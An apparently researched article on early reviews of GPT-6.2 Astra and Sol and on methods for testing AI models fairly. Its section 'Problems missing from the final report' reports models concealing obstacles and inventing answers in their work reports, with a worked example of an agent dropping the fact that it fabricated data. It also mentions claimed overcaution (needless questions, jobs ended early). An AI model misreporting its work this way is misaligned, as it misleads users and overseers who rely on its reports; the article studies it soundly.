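Browne also praised Astra in the same letter, calling it an excellent reviewer that finds problems other models miss. He thought its code had become much better, its prompts for subagents were quite good and its computer use was absurdly strong. Astra designed a new arrangement for his reverse proxy, the server between visitors and his app. The change saves him $25,000 a month, which is more than Opus's entire compiler project cost. He said Opus wouldn't have dared to explore that idea.

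数字生命卡兹克 put numbers on the reviewing. In this reviewer's normal routine, Claude writes the code and a script sends it to a GPT model for up to three rounds of checking. The test used problems from several real projects, with all three models at xhigh effort:

| Model | Problems found |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 84% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% |

Astra found over ten more bugs than the new Sol, but took about twice as long and cost about four times as much. The reviewer chose Sol for everyday checking. The results come from one person's simple test set and don't count false alarms, so a useless model that flagged every line would score 100%. Even so, the gap between 65% and 96% is large and matches Browne's experience.

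Code review avoids most of the problems in the long runs. The code already exists, so the model doesn't have to guess what the user wants built. The findings don't depend on each other, so a wrong one wastes a few minutes but doesn't affect the next. The job also has a clear end, when the model has read all the code.

The security company DeepBinary saw something similar on a larger scale when it had GPT-6.2 look for vulnerabilities in 12 Windows system files, with the safeguards switched off. 极客公园 reports that Astra found an average of 348.5 distinct vulnerabilities over two runs, for $4,072 in API charges. Ordinary subscribers can't repeat this, because the safeguards would block much of the work.

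Price is the other argument in Astra's favor. ifanr, which ran a review under a headline calling the early criticism a little unfair, collected two comparisons on 3D scenes from identical prompts:

| Scene | OpenAI model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat among glaciers | GPT-6.2 Astra: 41 minutes, $8.20 | Claude Fable 5.2: nearly 2 hours, $81.10 |
| Seaplane in the mountains | GPT-6.2 Sol: 31 minutes, $2.07 | Claude Opus 5.5: 2 hours 46 minutes, $31.85 |

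For the price of one run of the fishing boat test with Fable, a user could run it nine times with Astra and keep the best result. This works well when the user can judge the results at a glance. For a compiler that takes a week to build, the lost time matters much more than the price of the tokens, and nine runs would still produce nothing if they all got stuck.

### Problems missing from the final report

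OpenAI's own tests support one reason for distrusting Astra's reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a test called Blocker Deception. The model works on a task and runs into an obstacle, such as a missing file, and the test records whether it conceals the obstacle when it reports its work. 极客公园 gives the rates:

| Model | Obstacle concealed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.09% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 22.28% |
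| GPT-6.2 Sol | 24.08% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did this twice as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also tested what happens when the search tool breaks, and the rate of invented answers through the API rose from 7.58% to 23.00%. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the system card as finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with the omission of known obstacles as an exception.

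An omission can happen without a single false sentence. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to write a program that imports old customer records:

1. A subagent finds that the file of sample records is missing.
2. It makes up ten records so that it can carry on.
3. The program handles them correctly, and the subagent reports, "Import works. All tests pass. I used generated records because the sample file was missing."
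4. The main agent condenses twenty such reports into half a page and keeps only "Import works. All tests pass."
5. The owner runs the program on the real records, which contain accents and empty fields that the invented ones did not.

The word "deception" suggests a plan to mislead, which is hard to establish. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines how models misrepresent their work and finds that their written reasoning often contains no such plan. A typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done." The post leaves open whether the models intend to mislead or have a habit that has the same effect. The shop owner's customer records end up wrong in either case. The post also finds that models which cheat more on agent tasks tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. GPT-6.2's higher rates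 on both the obstacle test and the broken search tool fit that pattern, although the post calls its evidence for a general tendency weak.

The 22.28% applies only to tasks with an obstacle, not to all of Astra's reports. If one task in 20 has an obstacle, Astra conceals one in about 11 of every 1,000 tasks. Long projects are more likely to include a concealed obstacle because they contain many tasks. If a week's work runs into ten obstacles and the model reports on each one separately, with the same chance of omission every time, it would omit at least one in 92% of such weeks (1 − 0.7772¹⁰ ≈ 0.92). With the older GPT-6 Astra, the figure would be 69%, so reports on long projects already needed checking.

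Blocker Deception has little bearing on Browne's main complaints. When Astra stopped work on the *Outer Wilds* level, it told him the exact obstacle, which is the behavior the test rewards. The test also doesn't measure loops, early stopping or whether the report is understandable. It does give users a reason to ask for a separate list of everything the agent skipped, replaced or couldn't test. A second model can then compare that list with the record of what the agent did, since the agent may omit the same item from both its report and the list.

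### How far OpenAI's reply answers the complaints

Thibault Sottiaux replied that some reviewers had missed substantial changes made in the last three to four days before launch, which fits Browne's compiler project rather well. If the seven-day and four-day runs were consecutive, they must have started by about 6 November to end before the release. OpenAI made the late changes no earlier than about 13 November, so the week that left the compiler 56% slower was already over, or nearly over. At most, the four-day run without a change could have used the improved model.

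The reply is a weaker answer to criticism of the model's writing. 数字生命卡兹克 used an ordinary $200 subscription and apparently tested the finished model, publishing within hours of the release, but still found its plans unreadable. Sottiaux had already conceded that ease of use needed more work.

Later evidence doesn't suggest a sudden recovery either. On 27 November, Mowshowitz wrote that most feedback on Astra was still negative, though some people liked it and it was very useful to those who set up their jobs carefully. Some of that feedback probably repeats the early reviews. micjm's data are harder to dismiss, because they came out nine days after the launch and show the new models reasoning much less than their opponents. OpenAI also published the Blocker Deception results on launch day, and it would have had good reason to include a better figure if its late changes had brought the omissions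 back down to the old level.

Another explanation, from 新智元, is that OpenAI made Astra overcautious by training it too hard to avoid dangerous behavior. This could account for needless questions and jobs that end early. It doesn't explain why a week-long run made a compiler slower, and the article reports no experiment separating the effects of safety training from those of saving tokens or rushing the release.

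Browne's compiler remains the best project to rerun. He would need to start from the same code, use the same prompt and effort level, and let the released Astra work for seven days again. A faster compiler would support Sottiaux's account, though a single success could also be luck. Another week without progress would show that the late changes hadn't fixed the problem.

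## How to run a fair test and read its result

If Browne reran his compiler project and got a faster compiler, he would have one bad result and one good one from slightly different versions of Astra, with no good way to tell which to trust. A fair test requires planning the runs in advance and doing some arithmetic on the results.

### Record the setup

Willison's walking city is a good model because Willison published most of what another tester would need:

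| What to record | Willison's test of GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|
| Models | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Date | 17 November 2026, the day of the release |
| Effort level | Ultra |
| Tool | The command-line version of Codex |
| Prompt | Published word for word |
| Results | One animation per model, both published |
| Judge | Willison, who knew which model had made which |
| Time and cost | Not given |

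His post doesn't give the effort levels of the Claude and Gemini versions he preferred. This omission matters because effort level can affect results more than the choice of model does. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 an overall score of 35 at low effort and 58 at max, which cost ten times as much. In November, the company's top-ranked model scored only 8 points higher than GPT-6.2 Sol.

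A higher effort setting doesn't always give better results. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2“拉”了，一个神鬼二象性的模型* (roughly, "GPT-6.2 flops: a model half god, half ghost") that Andrew McGehee got better slides from Sol at low effort than at ultra. On Agents' Last Exam, Astra scored 78.3% at xhigh and 77.6% at max, according to 极客公园. Testers should use the setting they would choose for real work and record it.

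The date matters because a model can change under the same name, as Astra did in the days before its release. Testers should also check which model answered. OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, where Fable scored 72.8%. 极客公园 found a footnote showing that OpenAI had left out nine tasks in which a fallback model answered in place of Fable. Leaving them out is reasonable when comparing the two models, but paying customers get the fallback's answers too, so it would be best to publish scores with and without those tasks.

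### Decide what counts as success

People who look at the result first tend to choose standards that it meets. Epoch AI avoided this when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output against a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

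Hong and colleagues still count 65% as a failure, because a person who handed in such work would have to redo at least part of it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

A tester can mark some requirements as essential. In Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, an attempt that fails any "blocking" check scores zero, however good the rest of the code is. For a family website, keeping strangers out of the calendar should be essential, but matching colors should not.

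Testers should also choose the scoring rule in advance. SemiAnalysis published two rankings from GDPx, its benchmark of 206 professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that one ranking covers everything, while the other gives credit for partly correct work and leaves out three subjects in which safety filters sometimes block the models. They think either can be defended. But a tester who sees both rankings before choosing one can end up deciding which model wins.

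### Give every model the same prompt

Two days after the release, *I tested GPT-6.2 vs. Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 5 tasks* (Caswell, 2026) compared Astra with one of Google's newest models on everyday jobs. The headline includes the phrase "it wasn't even close" but doesn't name the winner. An earlier Tom's Guide test, *I ran 7 real-world prompts on Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, gave both models the same seven prompts, which covered tasks such as planning, editing and problem-solving.

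Astra and Hydrogen differ widely in price, so identical prompts alone don't make them an equal match. Hydrogen costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to 极客公园, which makes Astra more than five times as expensive. Sol, at $2 and $10, would have been a closer match. Buyers would roughly expect Astra to win at its price, so a clear win for Hydrogen would be a good reason to cancel an Astra subscription.

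Five tasks are also few enough for luck to produce a lopsided score. If two models are equally good, so that each task is a coin toss with no ties, these are the chances of each final score, whichever model comes out ahead:

| Score | Chance between equal models |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6% |
| 4–1 | 31% |
| 3–2 | 63% |

The result would be much evidence of a difference only if one model won all five tasks, and even that assumes the five verdicts are independent. With one judge they probably aren't, because a judge who likes short answers could prefer the terser model every time. Adding a second judge with different tastes would help more than adding a sixth task.

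Each prompt should go into a new conversation, with the chatbot's memory switched off and the same files attached. Follow-up messages should be equally helpful to each model. If only one model gets a helpful correction, the difference in results will partly reflect that correction.

### Repeat the job, then vary it

Suppose a model builds a working website on its first try. Let p be the chance that it succeeds on any one try. The chance of n successes in n tries is then pⁿ. A common way to express what such a result rules out is the 95% lower bound, the value of p at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

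pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For one success in one try, the bound is 5%. For six in six it is the sixth root of 0.05, about 61%.

| Perfect record | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 6 of 6 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

The bound is the lowest success rate that the results don't rule out, not an estimate of the model's actual rate. A model that succeeds on its only try may well succeed 99% of the time, but one try can't rule out a model that usually fails. A single failure is equally weak evidence, since it leaves open every success rate up to 95%. One failure among several tries lowers the bound sharply, from 61% for six successes in six to about 42% for five in six.

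The calculation assumes that p stays the same, that one try doesn't affect the next, and that the tester chose the number of tries beforehand and counted all of them. Stopping at the first success breaks the last assumption, and so does discarding a bad run because the server was slow.

Previous knowledge can justify a stronger conclusion. A tester who starts out believing that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely can be 95% sure, after one success, that the rate is above 22% (the square root of 0.05). After six successes the figure is 65%, close to the 61% in the table. The starting belief matters a lot after one try but very little after six, which is a good reason to run six.

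Repeating a prompt measures only how reliably the model handles that prompt. To find out whether the model can build websites in general, the tester has to vary the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated robot on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice rounds per task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so memorizing the practice room doesn't help.

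Testers at home should keep the same separation. They can polish a prompt on the family website, but should then score it on new jobs, such as a rota for a football club or a booking page for a village hall. *Humanity's First Exam* combines variation with repetition, which is why Astra's strict score was lower than its single-try score. If a tester has time for only ten runs, trying ten different jobs usually gives a better measure of a model's general ability than repeating one job ten times. Running five jobs twice each is a reasonable compromise, because it also shows whether the model is erratic.

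### Allow for who posts

Readers of social media rarely see every attempt. If a model can do a task one time in five and ten people each try it once, there is about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of them will succeed. A reader who sees only that person's post may think the task is easy for the model.

Unlike that model, a good one might succeed nine times in ten. If ten people try the good model, at least one will almost certainly have a success to post. The chance is 89% with the poor model, so a posted success is only about 1.1 times as likely with the good one and barely helps to tell the two apart. If one person instead announces a single try beforehand, a success is 4.5 times as likely with the good model (90% against 20%), even though the screenshot could be identical.

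Selective reporting can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model succeeds 95% of the time and a hundred people each try it once, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them will see a failure. People can be quicker to post failures when they already dislike a release, just as they are quicker to post successes when a release excites them. Browne's long account is less prone to this bias than most posts because he described successes and failures in the same letter.

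### Judge blind

In a blind comparison, the judge doesn't know which model produced which result. Haynes (2026) tried this in *I Blind-Tested 3 Gemini Models On Real SEO Questions*, using questions about search engine optimization, which means getting web pages to rank higher in search results. Gemini 4 Neon beat Hydrogen and the older 3.8 Flash on five of six questions.

If three models were equally good, one chosen in advance would win at least five of six only 1.8% of the time. The chance that any of the three would do so is 5.3%, which is the fairer figure if Haynes had no favorite. Haynes's result is better evidence than a 4–1 win between two models, and a preference for the newest model's name can't explain it. But the result comes from one person's questions in one field.

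Blinding a test at home takes a helper and a coin:

1. The helper runs the prompts and saves the results.
2. For each pair, a coin toss decides which result becomes A and which becomes B.
3. The helper removes model names from file names, page footers and comments in the code.
4. The judge scores each pair against the written requirements and hands over the scores.
5. Only then does the helper reveal the names.

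Willison's square video needed only different labels to work as a blind test. He asked for "GPT-6.2 Astra" and "GPT-6.2 Sol" on the two halves. With "A" and "B" instead, his readers could have voted before learning which model was which.

Some models are easy to recognize without a label. A judge who knows Astra's compressed prose or usual page layout may identify it, so it helps to ask judges to guess the model with every score. If they guess right much more than half the time in a two-model test, the test wasn't blind.

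### Read an Elo score

Larger blind tests often turn thousands of votes into Elo scores, which were devised to rank chess players. Artificial Analysis scores interactive 3D scenes this way, using human votes that 虎嗅网 describes as blind. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Astra 1318, Fable 5.2 1271 and Sol 1259.

Only the difference between two scores has a meaning. On the usual chess scale, the expected share of wins for a model that leads by d points is:

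1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Astra leads Fable by 47 points, so it should win about 57 of every 100 comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−47/400)) ≈ 0.567).

In the chess version, the winner takes points from the loser after every game, and takes more if the win was unexpected. With the common maximum of 32 points per game, Astra would gain about 14 for beating Fable (32 × 0.43), and Fable would gain about 18 for beating Astra (32 × 0.57). If Astra keeps winning 57% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out and the scores settle. If Astra starts winning more often, the gap grows until the win rate predicted by the formula matches the votes again.

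The top model for 3D work still loses to Fable 43% of the time, so Willison's preference for Fable's walking city is unsurprising given these scores. One more tester couldn't settle the matter either. If two models were equally good, a test with 200 votes would still give each of them between 43% and 57% of the votes about 95% of the time, so it takes several hundred votes to establish a lead this small. An average over many scenes can also hide a pattern, such as a model making excellent boats but dull versions of anything that walks.

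### Count the cost and the human help

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. In Willison's pelican drawings at max effort, the new Astra used so many more tokens than GPT-6 Astra that its drawing cost more despite the 20% price cut. The cut saves money only if the new model uses less than 25% more tokens (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

The comparison also includes what the extra money bought. Astra's pelican already has a clear riding pose at high effort. The max version costs 77 cents more and adds layered feathers, a trailing red scarf and a wing on the handlebars.

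When a model sometimes fails, the useful figure is the cost per usable result, which is the cost of one try divided by the success rate. An average task in Artificial Analysis's overall index costs $4 with Astra and $1.01 with Sol, according to 极客公园. On the model's fees alone, Astra has to succeed about four times as often as Sol to match its cost per usable result. If someone also spends ten minutes checking each result, at $30 an hour, each try costs $5 more, or $9 in total with Astra and $6.01 with Sol. Astra then has to succeed only about one and a half times as often. A higher hourly rate for checking strengthens the case for the more expensive model.

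Testers can easily leave human help out of a report. Mollick (2026) handled this well in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where he asked Fable to make a video for his readers. He printed the prompt and wrote that the video came "in one shot, with no feedback from me". That rules out corrections along the way, but strictly speaking it doesn't rule out choosing the best of several first attempts, so a careful tester also reports the number of attempts.

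极客公园 says Thomas Ricouard developed Paris Atlas and mentions repeated adjustments based on screenshots. The city is partly Ricouard's work if he spotted the faults in the screenshots, but mostly Astra's if it took and inspected them itself. A test report would show how much the person contributed if it listed the number of follow-up messages, the minutes of human work and anything fixed by hand.

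### Compare the result with independent benchmarks

A tester with six results can check them against organizations that have thousands. These are Artificial Analysis's scores from November, partly as 极客公园 relays them, with the October costs marked:

| Model | Overall | Coding agents | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 58 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 53 | $4.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 55 | – |
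| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 58 | $10.04 (October) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 49 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 53 | $6.24 (October) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 52 | $1.27 (October) |

Scores are comparable only when they come from the same version of an index. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave that model 61 overall and 67 for coding. The company has since made both indexes harder. Comparing September's scores with November's would suggest that the new Astra had gained one point overall and lost 14 in coding. On the same version of each index, it gained five points overall and stayed level in coding.

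The flat coding score fits the complaints from Browne and Every, and Kan and colleagues also call Astra bad at software engineering in their headline. Sol's score fell, mainly because it lost 14 points on a test of answering questions about existing code. Artificial Analysis found that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts, which a user would also notice in a progress report.

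Astra's lead in 3D matches what even its harshest critics conceded. Its overall gain is harder to reconcile with Mollick's view that the release brought no visible improvement. Half of the overall index covers science and general knowledge, including research-level physics, and Astra is particularly strong there. Few people try a new chatbot on research-level physics, so Mollick could easily have missed the gain.

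The average task cost 36% less with the new Astra, a bigger drop than the price cut alone can explain, even though the most expensive pelican drawing cost more than before. A mixture of long professional tasks is a better guide to a monthly bill than one drawing, but someone who mostly makes short requests at max effort may also see costs rise.

Another benchmark measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Astra guessed 59% of the time, Sol 55% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 8%. These rates cover only the questions a model can't answer correctly. If Astra knew 50 of 100 answers, it would guess wrongly on about 30 of the others and admit ignorance on 20. The result of a contest between Astra and Hydrogen could therefore depend on whether the judge looks up the facts, because a confident guess reads better than "I don't know".

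Other organizations also rank Astra near the top. It came first on GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. If all 206 tasks counted equally, the gap would be about six tasks, and a different choice of tasks could reverse it. An overall score can also hide a weaker result in one area. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports Epoch AI's figures for the previous model, which led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

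### What hands-on tests catch

Kan and colleagues think Astra has a bad reputation online because most influencers don't set problems hard enough to stretch the best models, so their verdicts mainly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. This may also explain why Gemini 4 Neon gets so much praise online and won Haynes's blind test, but came only sixth on GDPx with 10.1%.

The argument works well for one-line prompts but badly for Browne, whose compiler was so hard that Astra failed at it for eleven days. It also gives little weight to how pleasant a model is to work with. If a developer needs half an hour to decode a report, the job takes half an hour longer, but a benchmark that runs a program to check the final answer doesn't count that time. Kan and colleagues themselves find OpenAI's new models "extremely unpleasant to work with".

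Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Benchmark makers often calibrate their tests against earlier models rather than people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And AI companies sometimes train models for the test. A task from the tester's own week almost completely avoids the third problem, because no company has trained a model on that specific task.

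Testing models on real work also reveals errors of judgment that an answer key would not cover. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and the numbers were accurate, but the conclusion was wrong, and only someone who understood the experiment could see why. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but still crammed so much into a chart that its message was unclear.

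*GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, Mowshowitz's review of an earlier OpenAI release, argues that benchmarks give only a general sense of how the best models compare, and that choosing among them also requires using them and collecting other people's reports, even when those reports contradict each other. That seems right for judging qualities such as clarity and taste. But for measuring the success rate on a well-defined job, six counted tries are more useful than many contradictory reports.

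Epoch's method combines the two approaches, with real jobs and a written standard, and its results have moved quickly. In February, models failed every task that the researcher Anson Ho took from his own job. By October the leaders met 65% of a wider rubric, and Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The November round included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's own capabilities index. None of the six models met the standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*
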